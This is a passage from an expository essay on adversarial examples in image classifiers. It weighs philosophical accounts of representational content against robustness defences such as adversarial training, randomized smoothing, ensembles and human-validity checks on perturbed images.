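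Reznik and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier results. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only in small regions around ordinary photographs. A network can therefore share some sensitivities with people but still divide the space of images differently.

### Brain activity and AlexNet's hidden layers

Content-based explanations would gain support if a misclassified picture produced hidden states in a network like those produced by a real picture of the wrong thing. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, looked for a similar resemblance in AlexNet and in brain scans. They used 40 photographs, 40 altered copies that AlexNet mislabelled, and 40 noise images that it gave the original photographs' labels with more than 99% confidence. People see the altered copies as the original objects and the noise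 as noise.

In the early visual areas of the brain, the similarities between patterns of activity largely followed what people see. By contrast, although AlexNet gave a photograph and the matching noise image the same label, the two did not produce correspondingly similar activity in any of its intermediate layers. Only three people had their brains scanned, and one of them was an author.

The result for AlexNet does not rule out a shared hidden state, because overall similarity can miss one. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a noise image each produce a pattern of activity of length 100, and each pattern has a component of 20 along the direction that the last layer uses for "dog". If the patterns are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is

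$$\frac{20 \times 20}{100 \times 100} = 0.04.$$

The images look almost completely different but receive the same dog score. We can't tell from either number whether the images' shared component represents a dog.

### Content in the question and content in the answer

People supply the labels, and researchers limit how much a picture can be altered so that it will still look right to people. This is partly why Facchin thinks even the definition of a robust feature relies on cognitive content.

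Elsayed and colleagues define a mistake more carefully. They reject the definition of adversarial examples as pictures that a model and people classify differently, because no adversarial example could then fool people. A hurried person asked to identify prime numbers, for example, may be wrong when the machine is right. For pictures, they settle for the convention that the correct label is the one people gave the unaltered photograph, on the assumption that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows.

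Human judgements can help specify a question in this way without being part of the answer. Suppose a town bans lorries over 7.5 tonnes because residents dislike the noise, and a bridge in the town bends under a 7-tonne lorry. People call this a failure of the bridge because the ban allowed the lorry. To explain why the bridge bent, an engineer needs to know the weight of the lorry and the strength of the steel, not the residents' opinions.

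The budget in the definition of a robust feature is a set of allowed changes to a list of numbers. Once researchers have fixed that set, whether an attacker can reverse a feature is a mathematical question. Researchers chose the set because of how people perceive pictures.

Facchin's point has more force when the question is why the perturbation fools GoogLeNet and not people, because the answer has to describe human vision as well as GoogLeNet. People looking at the original panda on a screen never receive the perturbation, since it does not change the 8-bit picture. For larger perturbations, Zhou and Firestone suggest that human eyes may be too insensitive to fine detail and low contrast. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people see well. They think networks often rely on things that people can see but ignore.

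Either answer would put human perception in the explanation, but neither requires cognitive content. A researcher can measure how much contrast the eye needs, or how much a change of colour affects people's answers, without deciding what any state of the brain represents. The comparison is then between two systems that respond differently to the same change.

### An observer for whom the network is right

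A thought experiment makes the dependence on people clearer. Suppose the two measurements in the earlier example, which is based on the model of Ilyas and colleagues, are independent and distinguish pandas from gibbons. The first averages 1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.1 for pandas and −0.1 for gibbons, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a network relies mainly on it. When an attacker lowers a typical panda's second measurement from 0.1 to −0.1, the network classifies the panda as a gibbon.

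To people, a change of 0.2 in either measurement is negligible, so they still see a panda. A different observer might judge each change by how much that measurement normally varies. The attacker has moved the second measurement by ten standard deviations, so to this observer the picture looks nothing like the original. If the two animals are equally common, the first measurement favours "panda" by about 3,000 to 1, but the second favours "gibbon" by more than $10^{21}$ to 1. The observer therefore agrees with the network that the picture shows a gibbon.

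The robust measurement also differs between the two ways of judging similarity. The table shows how often a classifier using only one measurement would be right after the worst allowed change.

| Largest change allowed | First measurement only | Second measurement only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to either measurement | 95% | almost never |
| One standard deviation of each measurement | 84% | more than 99.99% |

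Facchin could argue from this that the function alone cannot explain the error. The network has the same weights in both rows, but a feature that is non-robust for people is the more robust one for the observer. So anyone who explains the error by saying that the network used a non-robust feature is also making a claim about people.

Egan could accept this and still deny that the explanation includes cognitive content. People and the observer differ in whether they call the answer a mistake, but both can give the same account of why the network answered "gibbon". The observer's sense of similarity can also be described without special vocabulary, since the second row of the table gives it as a distance.

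It is less certain that anyone can do this for people. Gaziv and colleagues made pictures that were closer to the originals than most photographs are to each other, but people saw different animals in them. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), even changes within the common limit of 8/255 sometimes affect what people see. Distance can also fail in the other direction, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's label the same. People differ in what they see, too. To study this, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made pictures near the boundary between two of a network's categories, such as bird and monkey. No known formula captures which pictures look alike to people, and for now it may be easier to say that people see a panda in both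 pictures. Facchin is right that researchers who talk this way use cognitive content, but they use it to say which errors need explaining.

A label can also be judged by the history of the picture rather than by an observer's sense of similarity. The original photograph was of a panda, and the attacker did not change that. If the right label is the name of the animal photographed, both the network and the observer are wrong. This standard cannot be applied to Reznik and colleagues' generated pictures, because no animal was photographed, so people's answers are the only standard for those pictures.

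### Heemskerk's test

Even if human judgements only help to define what needs explaining, the network's own states might have contents that belong in the explanation. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to play this role. First, the theory must distinguish a system's states by their content, so that a change of content makes a difference to the system. Second, a naturalistic relation between the state and the world must fix the content, regardless of what scientists find convenient to say.

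Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in monkeys meets both conditions. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. They found that a face cell's response depends on the dot product $a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of 50 numbers for the face and $a$ lists the cell's sensitivity to each number. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that the two types of cell compute the same function but differ in content.

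By the standard that applies to classifiers, however, they compute different functions. Two linear classifiers with different weights both take a dot product but give different answers. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the values in $a$. They depend on which properties of faces the cell responds to, and without those properties the theory would not explain how monkeys recognise faces. Egan would put such facts in the ecological component. Heemskerk thinks that component is too loose, because it covers anything that regularly accompanies a state. It would include hands, for example, because they usually accompany faces, even though they play no part in recognising faces.

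Heemskerk narrows the choice by allowing a state to represent only what the system can detect and its later stages can use. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it feeds treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist can tell the colours apart from the cell's activity, but the rest of the brain cannot, so the difference is not part of the content. Heemskerk also requires scientists to define contents in technical terms. Under this rule, Chang and Tsao's "shape" qualifies because they define it by measured points on the face, but the claim that the cells represent faces is only a gloss.

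### Which contents of a classifier pass

The content "gibbon", when assigned to one of GoogLeNet's outputs, does badly on this test. Swapping "gibbon" and "panda" in the list of labels after training would change the words the program prints but none of the numbers in the network.

Appealing to the VGG-16 unit that seemed to detect bird heads hardly improves the explanation. "Bird head" is an everyday term, and later layers receive only a number from the unit, which doesn't indicate whether a bird's head or an attacker's pattern produced it. Those layers can use only whatever raises the unit's activity, and the function the unit computes describes that most accurately.

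Pixel values may qualify as having content. A value in the red channel represents how much red light reached one part of the camera's sensor. The sensor fixes this relation, engineers can define it precisely, and the first layer uses the red values separately from the blue ones. If someone fed the blue values into the red channel, GoogLeNet would perform the same calculations but probably recognise fewer animals. If pixel values do have content, they can also misrepresent. In the altered panda image, each changed value indicates slightly more or less light than the camera received. But random noise of the same size makes pixel values wrong to a similar degree and rarely changes the label, so this misrepresentation does not explain why GoogLeNet answers "gibbon".

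A hidden state that tracked a precisely defined texture would be a stronger candidate. Suppose researchers had a formula for a fine texture that usually appears with gibbons, and showed that one direction in a hidden layer measures it and that later layers use the result. The content "this texture is in the picture" could then meet both of Heemskerk's conditions. But if the attacker had added that texture to the panda image, the hidden state would be correct that the texture was there. The label would be wrong because the texture normally appears with gibbons and this time did not. Egan puts this kind of fact in the ecological component.

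Facchin would need the state to represent something about the animal, such as gibbon fur, so that it misrepresented the altered panda. But Heemskerk's rule limits content to what the system can detect and use. Since the attack succeeded, GoogLeNet's later layers probably could not tell real fur from the attacker's pattern.

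## What each kind of explanation has contributed to robust models

Engineers have used all of these explanations to try to build classifiers that are harder to fool. An explanation can suggest a method, supply a proof that a network will resist certain attacks, or clarify what a robust network ought to do. But a method may work even if the idea behind it is wrong. For example, people once drained marshes to get rid of the bad air they blamed for malaria, and malaria declined because the mosquitoes lost their breeding grounds.

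Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. The measured value is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might lower it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

### Training on the worst perturbation

The most successful defence treats the classifier simply as a function to be improved. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst allowed damage to every image:

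$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacker's images. Engineers use projected gradient descent to approximate the inner maximum because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

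In the earlier example with 10,000 weak measurements, adversarial training would teach the classifier to rely on the one robust feature and ignore the measurements, which an attacker can reverse. Its ordinary accuracy would fall from 97.7% to 95%, but its accuracy under attack would rise from 2.3% to 95%.

The success of adversarial training is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The training minimises almost the same quantity that robustness tests measure, so it should help whatever causes adversarial examples. Its success does show that familiar architectures can compute much more robust functions than they learn from ordinary training.

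Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note in *MeanSparse* that networks trained on images perturbed by a single step along the sign of the gradient do not reliably resist attacks with many steps. If networks were nearly linear around each image, that single step would be close to the worst perturbation, and training on it would be enough. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete, at least for networks that have learned to resist single steps.

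Adversarial training also generalises poorly. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10. It withstood attacks on 98.2% of its training images but only 44.2% of new ones. It classified 87.6% of new, unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.9% for a network trained without attacks. They also found that the robust network's activity for an altered image and its original was similar through most layers and differed only near the end.

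### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each test as of July 2026. All four come from Amini and colleagues, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

| Images | Limit on the perturbation | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
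|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since the best ordinary models have different architectures and some were trained on extra data. Bunzel compared robust models with published results for ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, and found average accuracy losses from 4 points (CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit) to 14 points (CIFAR-100).

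Much of the recent progress has come from more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images each, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains.

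The formula suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same amount of computation as the previous record, a network with 79 million weights beat one with 267 million by about one percentage point. A larger run then reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10. The smaller network's result fits the law of robustness, which sets a minimum size but does not imply that larger networks will be more robust.

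### A guarantee from random noise

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains geometrically why random noise does little harm. The decision boundary is usually far from a photograph in random directions, though it is very close in some directions. Randomized smoothing uses this tolerance of noise to guarantee resistance to every small perturbation.

A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with an existing network, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top label has probability $p_A$, and no other label has a probability above $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

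$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5 and a top label that has a probability of 0.99, the other labels share at most 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

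The proof considers the worst network that could give the top label that probability. Such a network returns the label everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. After a move of length $r$, the probability of the label is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. For any other network with the same starting probability, the probability after the same move is at least as high.

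Testers have to estimate the probability from a sample, which limits the radius they can guarantee. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that the label's probability is above 0.9993. With noise of 0.25, that guarantees a radius of about 0.8. More noise allows larger guarantees but obscures more of the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares versions of the method on handwritten digits. With noise of 0.25, basic smoothing guaranteed correct answers within a radius of 0.75 for 69.0% of digits, and within a radius of 1 for none. With noise of 0.5, it guaranteed correct answers within a radius of 1 for 70.6%.

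Removing the noise before classifying each copy raised that last figure to 80.0%. Denoising also lets engineers protect a network not trained for the purpose. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) puts an image generator that removes noise in front of an existing ImageNet classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%.

These guarantees are hard to compare with RobustBench scores because they limit the total (L2) length of a perturbation rather than the largest change to any one value. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1. A radius of 1.16 covers a uniform change of only about 0.75/255 per value.

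Smoothing is the clearest case of a mathematically certified result. The proof requires no facts about features, human vision or what hidden units represent. But because it would also apply to any other procedure for labelling noisy pictures, it does not explain why the original network was easy to fool.

### Ensembles that do not share weaknesses

The theory of transfer suggests combining networks whose gradients point in different directions, so that a perturbation that fools one network has little effect on the others. Suppose $k$ networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length. An attacker who knows all the networks can step in a direction that has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each gradient. If the networks are nearly linear and equally hard to fool, fooling all of them takes a perturbation $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as fooling one. With three networks, the perturbation is only about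 1.7 times as long, and making it ten times as long would take a hundred networks.

Keeping so many gradients perpendicular may also be difficult, because training on the same task tends to align them. In the *TRS* experiments, perpendicular gradients protected a group of networks only when the networks were also smooth, which supports the theoretical claim that curvature matters as well as alignment. However, smoothness may have helped mainly by making each network harder to fool rather than by reducing transfer.

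### Removing fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues' robustified training images follow directly from the theory of non-robust features, but they worked poorly as a defence. Training on them lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points and gave far less robustness than adversarial training, which engineers need anyway to make the images.

The experiment is still better evidence for its theory than adversarial training is for any theory, because it changed only what should matter if the theory is correct.

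The same theory also led to the current records. Amini and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without removing them, and tried to block what remained. Their method leaves the trained weights alone and adds a step before each activation function. If a channel (one of the numbers computed at each position in the picture) has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over the training images, the step replaces a value $a$ by

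$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.2$, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2. The method raised the best robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

This supports the theory of non-robust features less than it seems to. Amini and colleagues assume that small variations around the mean carry the non-robust features, because values that occur often carry little information. But the step makes the function flat where activations are most common, so it would reduce the effect of a small perturbation even if those variations carried no features. The gradient through the step is also zero in that range, which can hinder an attack without making the network more robust. The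 gain therefore counts as robustness only if it persists under attacks designed to get around the step.

### Penalties on gradients and attributions

If a network's output depends strongly on scattered pixels, an obvious remedy is to penalise the gradient during training. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 as a way to make networks both more robust and easier to interpret. For a small perturbation, the largest possible loss within an L2 budget is about

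$$L(x) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2,$$

so training with a penalty on the length of the gradient approximates adversarial training. The approximation ignores curvature. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.1 and the budget is 0.5. The formula predicts that the loss can rise by 0.05, but if moving the input by a distance $r$ can change the gradient by up to $8r$, the loss may rise by another 1.

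Researchers have also penalised attributions that change when the input changes slightly. Take the loss as the output to be explained, the original image $x$ as the baseline, and an altered image $x'$ as the input. By completeness, the integrated gradients $\text{IG}_i$ add up to the change in the loss, so

$$L(x') = L(x) + \sum_i \text{IG}_i \;\le\; L(x) + \sum_i |\text{IG}_i|.$$

Adversarial training minimises the worst value of the left side. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed minimising the worst value of an expression like the right side. Their method also penalises a perturbation that gives two pixels scores of 0.5 and −0.5, even though the scores cancel and leave the loss unchanged.

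Both penalties may therefore produce robust networks because they limit how much the loss can rise. That limit would hold even if nobody could interpret a pixel map, so the success of such methods does not show that readable attributions cause robustness.

### Gradients that people can read

Robust networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret. The gradient map of an adversarially trained classifier often shows the outline of the object, while that of an ordinary classifier looks like static. One explanation is that adversarial training leaves a network with the features that people use, so that the network and people come to represent the same things. This would support Facchin's view, but the gradients can also be explained without reference to content.

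Christian Etmann and colleagues (2019) pointed out that geometry alone produces some of the resemblance. The gradient of a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ is $w$, and the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the image. If the image has a length of 100 and lies a distance of 1 from the boundary, the cosine is only 0.01, about what one would expect between random directions in 10,000 dimensions. If the boundary is 20 away, the cosine is 0.2. Any such classifier that is hard to fool on an image must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image (or its negative).

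Another explanation starts from the fact that photographs differ from one another in limited ways. Most changes to a photograph's pixels produce static that never distinguishes one animal from another. Suraj Srinivas and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network's gradients look meaningful when the network has learned to ignore such changes. The gradient then lies in directions in which real photographs differ, so a map of it looks like part of a photograph. This also explains why networks trained on images with added random noise have readable gradients, as Simran Kaur and colleagues found in 2019. In Egan's terms, this explanation combines the function the network computes with a fact about the environment.

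Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, used readability to estimate robustness without running attacks. They measured how well the edges in an image matched the edges in its gradient map. They then used this score to predict which of two models would be more robust in attack-based tests, drawing the pairs from 38 image classifiers and models that combine images with text. The predictions were usually right. On unlabelled public images, they were right for about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking became much less accurate when the researchers shuffled the positions in the gradient maps. Wang and colleagues regard a general theory of the connection between readability and robustness as an open problem.

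Even so, a readable gradient does not guarantee that a network is robust, as an ensemble from 2024 showed.

### An ensemble modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from a difference between human and machine vision. Human eyes constantly make small movements and see less detail away from the centre of gaze, so people do not see a single still picture. To imitate this, they gave a 152-layer ResNet four versions of each image, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour.

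They also observed that an attack that makes the last layer classify a picture of a dog as a car often leaves the intermediate layers responding as they do to dogs. They therefore trained a separate classifier on each of many layers and combined their outputs with a rule based on a kind of auction. The rule rescales the scores so that no layer can dominate, then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each label. If an attacker raises the "car" score by 30 in one of ten layers, the average rises by 3, but the third-highest score may not change.

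Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their ensemble reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Attacks on the ensemble produced changes that people could recognise as the target object. They proposed that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the ensemble with its public code and found that its randomness and combining rule had made the earlier attacks less effective. The loss changed so erratically from point to point that its gradients were of little use for guiding an attack. The table shows how accuracy fell on 100 test images as the researchers improved the attack.

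| Attack, with changes of up to 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

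The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its code mistakenly measured each round of changes from the previous altered image instead of the original, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (January 2025) reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the ensemble.

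The ensemble was still more robust than an ordinary network, whose accuracy such attacks usually reduce to zero, so the idea taken from eye movements may have some value. But much of its apparent robustness came from making the attacker's search harder. The ensemble is also evidence against the proposed link between meaningful attacks and robustness, because it was easy to fool even though its gradients were readable. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had readable gradients and was easy to fool.

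### Training networks to see more like people

Other researchers have tried to make networks rely on the same information as people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that ImageNet classifiers depend heavily on texture, while people depend more on shape. They repainted the training photographs in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. Networks trained on these images relied more on shape and were more accurate on images with ordinary damage such as noise.

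Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on the theory's apparent confirmation by separating the use of shape from the variety of styles in training. They found no clear correlation between a network's reliance on shape and its resistance to noise and blur. The varied styles accounted for the improvement, and the greater reliance on shape was a by-product. Resistance to noise and blur also differs from resistance to an attacker, who searches for the most harmful change.

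Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, an early stage of vision in the brain. The new network was harder to fool, but part of the gain came from the random noise in the model. Noise can help for reasons unrelated to the brain, as randomized smoothing shows.

Conversely, making networks more robust may make them more similar to brains. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence that images designed with adversarially trained networks control the activity of visual neurons in monkeys better than images designed with ordinary networks. They also describe an earlier study with small images in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. In their own study, however, the more robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more often, which counts against a close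 link in either direction.

### Altered images that people also misread

Human perception has had more influence on what researchers mean by robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their formula that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

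To find out why accuracy should level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the altered images and were correct about 64% of the time. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the images. They called an image invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, gave it the original label. They found 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, such as "deer" for a picture that had originally shown a horse. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

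The two figures of 90% may match closely by coincidence. All three people were on the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. Accuracy on the altered images was 25% lower than on the originals, so the attack caused much, but not all, of the error. A network that reached 90% might still make different mistakes from people.

Later work supports the claim that attacks on robust models can change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a lecture audience that, like the ensemble, saw an altered picture of a house as a road and an altered picture of the sea as a mountain. The audience saw only these two pictures and chose from a short list of labels.

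Other work suggests that human error does not yet limit the robustness of networks. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently accept a far greater variety of inputs for each label than people would. So did CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. At full size, the set of images that CLIP matched with a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for a real description such as "a photo of a bedroom". They conclude that networks cannot be fully robust until the sets of inputs they accept for each label shrink to roughly the size of the human ones. This gives engineers a target, but the evidence is correlational and does not show that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

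### What a robust network should do

Adversarial training requires a network to keep the original label everywhere within the budget. If a small change can turn a horse into something people see as a deer, adversarial training teaches the network to keep answering "horse". A smoothing certificate has the same problem, because it can prove that the answer will stay the same throughout a region even if people would see a deer in part of it. In that part, the certificate guarantees that the network will disagree with people. A mathematical proof that a network meets a definition of robustness therefore does not show that the definition is the one people want.

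Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose removing invalid images from the test. Removing them raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. They also want attacks that produce only images people would still label correctly. This would make human judgement part of the definition of robustness, but it would not show that a network's hidden states have the same contents as people's perceptions.

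The proposal also makes scores harder to compare. AutoAttack alters each image differently for each network, so a picture of a horse may become a convincing deer in an attack on one network but still look like a horse in an attack on another. People would have to judge a new set of images for every model, or engineers would need a formula that predicts what people see better than the distance between pixel values does.
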